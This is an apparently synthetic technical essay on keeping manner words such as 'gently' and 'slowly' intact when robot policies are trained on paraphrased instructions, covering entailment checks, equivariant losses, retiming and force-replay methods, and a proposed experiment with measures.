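1. Split both instructions into task and manner. The task part covers the action, objects, places, counts and order. The manner part covers force, speed, caution and care, including any that a verb implies.
2. Test entailment in each direction by looking for a counterexample. Could a robot obey the original and disobey the rewording? Could it obey the rewording and disobey the original? A language model can do this for a large dataset, and asking it to describe the offending movement makes its answers easier to check than a bare verdict of "equivalent".
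3. Name the quantity that would differ if the manner had changed, such as grip force, landing force or time. If nobody can name one, the word may be only politeness, or the constraint may be too vague to test.
4. Send doubtful pairs to a person, along with the scene and any earlier conversation.

The table applies the procedure to six rewordings.

| Original | Rewording | Does the original entail the rewording? | Does the rewording entail the original? | What to measure | Decision |
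|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gently put the glass on the shelf" | "Softly put the glass on the shelf" | Yes | Yes | Landing force, which should stay the same | Paraphrase |
| "Gently put the glass on the shelf" | "Put the glass on the shelf" | Yes | No | Landing force | Changed constraint |
| "Put the bowl on the plate" | "Gently lower the bowl onto the plate" | No | Yes | Landing force | Changed constraint |
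| "Gently pick up the bottle" | "Lightly pick up the bottle" | Unclear | Unclear | Grip force and smoothness of the lift | Ask a person |
| "Pass me the cup" | "Could you quickly pass me the cup?" | Unclear | Yes | Time until the person has the cup | Ask a person |
| "Turn on the stove" | "Carefully turn on the stove" | No | Yes | Force on the knob and distance from nearby objects | Changed constraint, probably a small one |

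The procedure also works for chat models and software agents. "Clean up the database, but ask before deleting anything" entails "clean up the database", but not the reverse. The measure here is how often the agent deletes something without asking.

Reviewers of doubtful pairs should answer the two entailment questions separately and record a reason for each rejection. If Li and colleagues had done this, we would know how many of their 78 rejections concerned manner. At least two reviewers should judge each pair so that the developer can report how often they disagree. If they still disagree after looking at the scene, the safest choice is to keep the pair out of paraphrase training.

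Li and colleagues spent only $7.25 on generating and judging their whole set, so a developer can afford to run the automatic steps on every pair. People need to review only the doubtful pairs and a random sample of those that passed. Without that sample, they would never find the errors that the filters missed.

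## How can a model be trained and tested for both?

A model can tolerate rewording and still follow "gently" if its training data show the movement changing with the manner requested but not with the phrasing alone. Researchers have found ways to make such data for speed and for force. There is still no test of whether paraphrase training then undoes what the model learned about manner. Such a test could use existing technology, but it would have to measure force or speed directly.

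### A matching change in the output

Pres and colleagues write the difference between invariance and equivariance as two equations. For a model *f*, an input *x* and an edit *g*,

invariance: f(g(x)) = f(x)

equivariance: f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

Here *g′* is the change that the edit *g* should cause in the output. If *g* adds "gently" to "put the glass on the shelf", *g′* might cut the landing force by three quarters and leave the glass in the same spot. If *g* replaces "put" with "place", *g′* leaves the output unchanged, and the second equation reduces to the first. The two requirements don't conflict, since they apply to different edits.

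The bottle example shows what this means for training. The ordinary demonstrations there had a grip of 18 N and the gentle ones 4 N, and a consistency loss pulled the two predictions together. An equivariant loss would instead penalize departures from a chosen difference *d*:

λ(F_plain − F_gentle − d)²

Minimizing this together with the ordinary squared errors gives

F_plain − F_gentle = (14 + 2λd) / (1 + 2λ)

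With d = 0, this is the consistency loss again. With d = 14, the gap stays at 14 N for any λ. If the developer wrongly sets d = 10, the gap at λ = 1 is 11.3 N. So the developer has to know roughly how much softer "gently" should be.

Pres and colleagues also allow looser rules, which require the outputs to be related in a particular way when the inputs are related in a particular way. For example, a rule could require only that adding "gently" to the input lowers the force. This specifies the direction of the change, unlike the antonym-based penalties described earlier.

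Robot developers mostly edit the instruction and the recorded movement together, then train on the result as an ordinary demonstration.

### Changing the words and the movement together

For speed, the matching change is easy to compute. A recording is a list of small movements, and *TempoVLA* describes how to merge or split them. To train at speed *s* = *q*/*p*, where the fraction is in lowest terms, the method adds up *q* consecutive movements and divides the total into *p* equal steps. At double speed, two movements of 1 cm become one of 2 cm. At three-quarter speed, three movements become four shorter ones. The arm ends up in the same place either way. The method never merges movements across a change of direction or the opening or closing of the gripper.

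Each instruction then gets a prefix such as "Perform the task at 0.75x speed." The researchers trained π0.5 on LIBERO at seven speeds and compared the speed they asked for with the speed they got.

| Requested speed | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual speed | 0.52 | 0.76 | 1 | 1.19 | 1.37 | 1.46 | 1.58 |
| Success (%) | 95.0 | 96.3 | 96.9 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 95.6 | 89.4 |

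The robot matched the commanded speed closely up to about 1.25 times normal, then fell behind, partly because its low-level controller could not keep up with the large steps involved. A similar policy on a physical arm was given commanded speeds of 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5 times normal and moved at 0.63, 1.29 and 1.48 times normal.

Learning several speeds did not hurt the robot's performance at normal speed. In simulation, a policy trained at one speed succeeded in 96.7 percent of attempts, almost the same as the 96.9 percent above. On the physical arm, success at normal speed rose from 80 to 88 percent, a difference of only four attempts in 50. The researchers suggest that the policy can no longer memorize one movement for each camera image, because the same image now appears with several movements.

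They also tried giving the command without words, either by feeding the number into the network's layers or by giving each speed its own learned tokens. Neither worked better than the sentence. So a few words in the prompt can control how a robot moves as well as a dedicated input can, provided the recordings vary with the words.

Force takes more work, since the path of the arm does not determine how hard the gripper squeezes. In *Tacinf*, Wu and colleagues use the replay method from *Tabero*, with the gripper at 100, 25 and 10 percent of its normal stiffness. They also scale down the damping, because the force at first contact depends on damping and on how fast the gripper closes. They don't add adverbs to tasks that need a lot of force anyway, such as wiping a blackboard.

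Many of the gentle replays fail, and the developers have to discard them. Averaged over four LIBERO suites, 60 percent of replays completed the task at full stiffness and 36 percent did at a tenth of that stiffness. On the Spatial suite, the share fell from 42 to 7 percent. The remaining examples of "gently" therefore come mostly from tasks that tolerate a light grip, and a policy may learn the word less well for objects that are hard to hold.

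Wu and colleagues also trained policies only on simulated recordings and ran them on a physical arm, using three grocery items. The table shows the difference in average grip between firm and gentle instructions for the four most successful policies, which differ in the kind of touch signal they receive and their base model.

| Policy's touch input | Firm minus gentle, simulation (N) | Firm minus gentle, physical arm (N) | Success, physical arm (%) |
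|---|---|---|---|
| Forces (first version) | 12.2 | 2.9 | 98.3 |
| Forces (second version) | 12.1 | 3.8 | 92.5 |
| Markers on the sensor surface | 12.5 | 6.2 | 96.7 |
| Images from the sensor | 11.8 | 4.7 | 88.3 |

The words had between a quarter and half as much effect on the physical arm as in simulation. Success rates carried over much better: across eight policies, the correlation between simulated and physical success was 0.998, or 0.961 without the two that always failed. The policy with the highest success rate on the physical arm also showed the smallest difference between firm and gentle. A test of manner words should record both the forces a policy predicts and those the sensors measure, because the arm's force sensors are imprecise and Wu and colleagues attribute some of the mismatch between the two to the gripper's controller settings.

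An earlier project changed the movement by adjusting a few numbers instead of editing whole recordings. Spiegel and Konidaris (2021), in *Guided Policy Search for Parameterized Skills using Adverbs*, gave an agent a skill with adjustable parameters *τ*, such as the height and time at which a thrown ball should hit a wall. After each attempt, a person comments with an adverb phrase *l*, such as "a little higher", and the agent shifts its parameters:

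τ_new = τ + Λ(l, τ)

The agent learns the function *Λ* from pairs of attempts. It performs the skill with two random settings, a person or program describes how the second attempt differed from the first, and the description becomes the label for the change in *τ*. Thirty examples labeled by a program were enough for the ball, and fifty labeled by crowd workers were enough for a simulated arm that slides a puck. The agent then needed 2.1 attempts on average to hit its target with the ball, compared with 34.1 for a standard search method that received only a score after each attempt. For the puck, the averages were 3.6 and 16.3. The comparison slightly favors the agent, because feedback such as "higher" includes the direction of the needed change, which a score lacks.

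This approach suits words like "slowly", which Davidson found awkward because they need something to compare with. Here, that is always the previous attempt. But Spiegel and Konidaris built the meanings by hand, turning "a little higher and much more to the left" into the numbers 1 and −3, and the agent must learn a new *Λ* for each skill. They mention cracking an egg gently as a motivation but tested no words about force.

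### Speed and quality as labels

π0.7, a VLA with about 5 billion parameters that the robotics company Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026, learns from variation that was already in its data. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, trained it on recordings of very uneven quality, including failures and attempts by earlier models. They attached up to three labels to describe how the robot had done the task:

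- speed, which is the length of the episode in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500
- quality, a score from 1 to 5
- mistake, which records whether the robot made an error in that part of the episode

A prompt for peeling vegetables might include "Speed: 8000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false." An operator can fill in the same fields when the robot is in use. In its own announcement, *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence presents the desired episode length as a way to set the robot's speed.

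Ai and colleagues left out all three labels in 15 percent of training examples, so that the model could also run without them. In the terms of the bottle example this is deletion, which creates no false labels. It also allows a technique called classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates whatever difference the labels make:

guided output = output with labels + β × (output with labels − output without labels)

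They used values of β from 1.3 to 2.2. In principle, a developer could do the same for "gently". If the word lowered a predicted grip only from 18 N to 14 N, guidance with β = 1.7 would lower it further, to 14 + 1.7 × (14 − 18) = 7.2 N. These numbers are only illustrative, because the real method works on each step of generating a movement. Guidance can't help a model that ignores the word completely, because the difference it multiplies is zero.

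The robot did better at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes when trained with the labels than without them, especially in successes per hour. Ai and colleagues also ranked their laundry recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the top 30, 50, 80 and 100 percent, with and without labels. Adding the worse recordings could hurt the models trained without labels, while those trained with labels kept improving.

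These results show that labels help a model learn from mixed recordings, but not that the robot takes twice as long when someone doubles the number after "Speed". In their experiments, Ai and colleagues always asked for the highest quality, no mistakes and a fast episode (the 15th percentile of lengths for the task). They report no test in which they changed only the speed label and timed the robot.

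### Is a label as good as a word?

A robot that obeys "Speed: 8000" may still ignore "slowly". The label always appears in the same place and format, so the model can learn to respond to it without connecting it to anything a person would say. The label also gives the length of an episode, which can be long because the robot moved slowly or because it dropped the peeler twice. Ai and colleagues note that faster episodes often contain fewer mistakes. Asking for a long episode could therefore make the robot fumble instead of moving carefully, although the mistake label should help the model tell the two apart.

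*TempoVLA* has a cleaner label, since its slow recordings are slow throughout. Its main experiments specify speed only with numbers that appeared in training, but the method doesn't require this. The same recordings could be labeled "slowly" and "take your time" at 0.75 times normal speed, and "quickly" at 1.25 times.

A language model could also turn the user's words into a label. *TempoVLA* includes a similar method, in which GPT-4o picked the speed for the next stretch of movement during the task, based on the scene rather than a user's adverb. The physical arm succeeded in 96 percent of attempts with this method, compared with 88 percent at a fixed normal speed.

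A separate field for manner protects it from careless paraphrases, because a program that rewrites the instruction never changes the field. But this approach depends entirely on the translator, which has to specify how slow "slowly" is and must not drop the word, as the rewriter from Watts and Cui might.

### Two cheaper steps

A developer who already trains on paraphrases can start by adding a rule to the rewriting prompt that manner words must stay the same, then using a short program to check that they do. This prevents rewrites from deleting, inserting or swapping adverbs with little extra work, though a word list won't catch a verb such as "toss", which implies manner. The model also never learns that "softly" resembles "gently". Developers who want that variety can allow synonyms that pass the two-way entailment test.

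Correcting the instructions can't help if the dataset contains no gentle movements. The second step is therefore to add pairs of demonstrations that show the same task in the same scene and differ only in manner, with instructions that differ only in the manner word. People can demonstrate kinds of manner that no formula produces, such as keeping a hot pan away from a child. But recording is slow, and Hou and Zhao's results with new destinations suggest that a few pairs may have little effect in a large dataset unless they appear more often during training.

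| Method | What it needs | What it can teach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed manner words | A rule and a check | Nothing new, but prevents false labels | No use if the data never vary in manner |
| Contrasting pairs | New recordings | Any manner a person can demonstrate | Slow, and easily diluted |
| Retiming (*TempoVLA*) | Existing recordings | Speed | Falls behind at high speeds |
| Replay at several forces (*Tacinf*) | A simulated copy of each task and a policy that predicts force | Grip force | Many gentle replays fail, and the effect shrinks on a physical arm |
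| Parameter shifts (Spiegel and Konidaris) | A skill with a few adjustable numbers | Whatever those numbers control | One skill at a time |
| Episode labels (π0.7) | Episode lengths and human ratings | Speed and quality | The model may not connect labels with ordinary words |

Retiming looks like the most efficient method for speed, since it needs no new recordings and doesn't seem to reduce success at moderate speeds. There is no equally easy method for force. "Carefully" is harder still, because it combines speed, force and attention to risk, and none of the automatic methods produces more than one of these.

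### The missing experiment

A fair test has to begin with a model design and a dataset that teach the model to follow manner words. The *Tabero* setup qualifies because its policy predicts force and its dataset includes gentle demonstrations at 25 percent stiffness. (At 10 percent, too many objects fall.) The experimenter would add demonstrations at a middle level, perhaps 50 percent, with no adverb in the instruction. The test needs these ordinary demonstrations so that the experimenter can insert a false "gently" into their instructions.

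The next step is to write one set of correct paraphrases and make three copies, each with errors only in the manner words. The first copy drops some of the adverbs, the second adds an adverb to some ordinary instructions, and the third swaps "gently" and "firmly" in some instructions. Because the four sets are otherwise identical, any difference between the policies trained on them comes from the manner words. A fifth policy, trained on the original instructions alone, is the matched control.

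The table gives a prediction for each policy, calculated from the bottle example. It assumes that grips of 4, 18 and 32 N are equally common and that the model learns the average force for each manner word. The rewriter makes each kind of error in 20 percent of the instructions where that error is possible. It inserts "gently" and "firmly" equally often, and a swap always replaces one with the other.

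| Training instructions | Grip for "gently" (N) | Grip with no adverb (N) | Grip for "firmly" (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 4 | 18 | 32 |
| Correct paraphrases | 4 | 18 | 32 |
| Some adverbs deleted | 4 | 18 | 32 |
| Some adverbs inserted | 5.3 | 18 | 30.7 |
| Some adverbs swapped | 9.6 | 18 | 26.4 |

With balanced data, the predicted damage from insertion is small. It is much larger when gentle demonstrations are rare, as in the earlier example where a 5 percent insertion rate raised the grip for "gently" to 14 N. The experimenter should therefore run one version with balanced data and one with few gentle demonstrations.

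It would be worth adding another set of correct paraphrases that keeps "gently" and "firmly" fixed while rewording everything else, to compare with a set that allows "softly" and "tightly". It would also be worth repeating the deletion condition with a consistency loss, since deletion should be harmful only when that loss is used.

The same design works for speed, using retimed recordings and the words "slowly" and "quickly". Speed and force are best tested in separate experiments, because a gripper that closes faster also hits the object harder.

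### What to measure

Each test comparison keeps the starting scene and random seed the same and changes only the adverb in the instruction. The instruction contains a trained adverb, an unseen synonym, no adverb, or an irrelevant word such as "now". If "now" changes the grip as much as "gently" does, the policy is reacting to unfamiliar wording rather than to meaning.

*Tacinf* provides two suitable measures of force: the average grip while the object isn't slipping, and the peak grip, which is the average of the top 5 percent of readings. For speed, the time between lifting the object and reaching the target is a better measure than the length of the whole attempt, because a second try at a failed grasp makes the attempt longer without making the arm slower.

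Let F_w be the average force for the word *w*. The experimenter then reports two numbers:

gap = average F_w over the firm words − average F_w over the gentle words

spread = largest F_w − smallest F_w within one group of synonyms

A good policy has a large gap between firm and gentle instructions and a small spread among near-synonyms. The *Tabero* policy trained at 10 percent stiffness shows why both matter. It gripped at 3.7 N for its trained gentle words and 14.5 N for "lightly", a spread of 10.8 N, though some of that spread could be legitimate because "lightly" may not be a true synonym. It gripped at 32.4 N for the firm words and 18.1 N for "forcefully", a spread of 14.3 N. The gap between the two groups was about 16 N, so the policy distinguished firm from gentle but treated near-synonyms very differently. A policy that ignored every adverb would have a spread of zero and would score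 perfectly on any test that measures only consistency.

Counting only successful attempts excludes those in which the robot went to the wrong object, but it also excludes the lightest grips, which drop the object. That would make a policy that follows the manner constraint look less gentle than it is. A better rule is to count every attempt in which the gripper closes on the right object, whatever happens afterward, and to report the success rate separately.

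The test also needs enough attempts. Suppose the grip varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 5 N, an illustrative figure. The effect of "gently" is a difference between two averages, and comparing two policies means taking the difference between two such effects. With *n* attempts for each policy and instruction, the standard error of that comparison is

√(4 × 5² / n) = 10 / √n

With 50 attempts this is 1.4 N, too coarse to detect the 1.3 N change predicted in the table for "gently" after insertion. With 450 attempts (50 on each of nine tasks), it is 0.5 N. But more attempts can't average out chance differences between training runs, so each condition also needs several separately trained policies.

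### Which results would count

The most worrying result would be a smaller gap after training on correct paraphrases than after training on the originals. The arithmetic doesn't predict this, so it would mean the model had generalized from harmless rewording to ignoring manner. Developers would then need contrasting pairs or an equivariant loss, because better paraphrases would not solve the problem.

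If the gap shrinks only after insertion and swapping, false labels are the cause, and fixing the manner words should be enough. The worry would then be justified for careless pipelines but not for paraphrase training in general.

If training on correct paraphrases reduced the spread but left the gap equally large, that would count against the worry, because the policy would have learned to respond to "softly" without losing its response to "gently". The experimenter should decide in advance what "equally large" means, for example within 10 percent, because failing to find a difference in a small experiment is weak evidence that there is none.

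A version for chat models would take fewer resources. Zhu and colleagues' measure of excess editing could replace force, and "keep as much of the original code as possible" could replace "gently". The training targets would have to include both small and large repairs of the same programs, each paired with the matching request. The spread would be measured across different ways of asking for a small edit, and the gap would be measured between requests that ask for a small edit and requests that don't.

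### Why success rates can't replace these measures

Running the experiment on an existing benchmark and comparing success rates can be badly misleading. *Faster and Better?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows this using work on VLA acceleration, which reduces the time a policy needs to compute its actions. Some acceleration methods only approximate the original policy's calculations, yet they scored higher than the original on some tasks. The researchers checked what the robots had done and found 22 bugs and four design limitations across seven benchmarks.

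In one task, the robot has to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. An accelerated policy knocked the bottle off the table, and when it rolled into the area that counted as the bin, the benchmark recorded a success. When Chen and colleagues added a check that the gripper had been above the bin just before the bottle fell, the accelerated policy's success rate dropped from 28 to 22 percent, below the original policy's, which stayed at 24. In another task, some instructions call for two arms, but the benchmark checks only where the bread ends up, so a robot that uses one arm can still pass.

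Neither case involves an adverb, but both have the same cause as the problem with "gently". The instruction describes how to act, but the score depends only on where things end up. A benchmark can also require something the instruction doesn't mention. In a task to place a shoe on a mat, the toe had to point one way for the placement to count. Accepting both directions raised the original policy's score from 65 to 74 percent and the accelerated policy's from 68 to 69 percent.

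Several of the bugs come from the instructions. Chen and colleagues warn that a language model's varied rewordings of an instruction may not all describe the same task. LIBERO-Plus sometimes attached unrelated task data to an instruction, or gave the robot a prompt meant for the language model that rewrites instructions. VLAs' performance there fell by 14 to 50 points when the instruction changed, and some of that drop may be due to these errors.

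Other bugs would spoil the proposed experiment even with force sensors. In RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, the random seed fixes the scene but not the instruction, so two runs with the same seed can use different wordings. An experimenter who wants to change only the adverb has to set the whole sentence by hand. Unrealistic object masses can also distort results. On one RoboTwin task, correcting them moved the original policy from 21 points behind an accelerated one to 5 points ahead. If a simulated carton is too light, a grip too weak to hold a real one will still hold it, and "gently" will seem easier to obey than it is.
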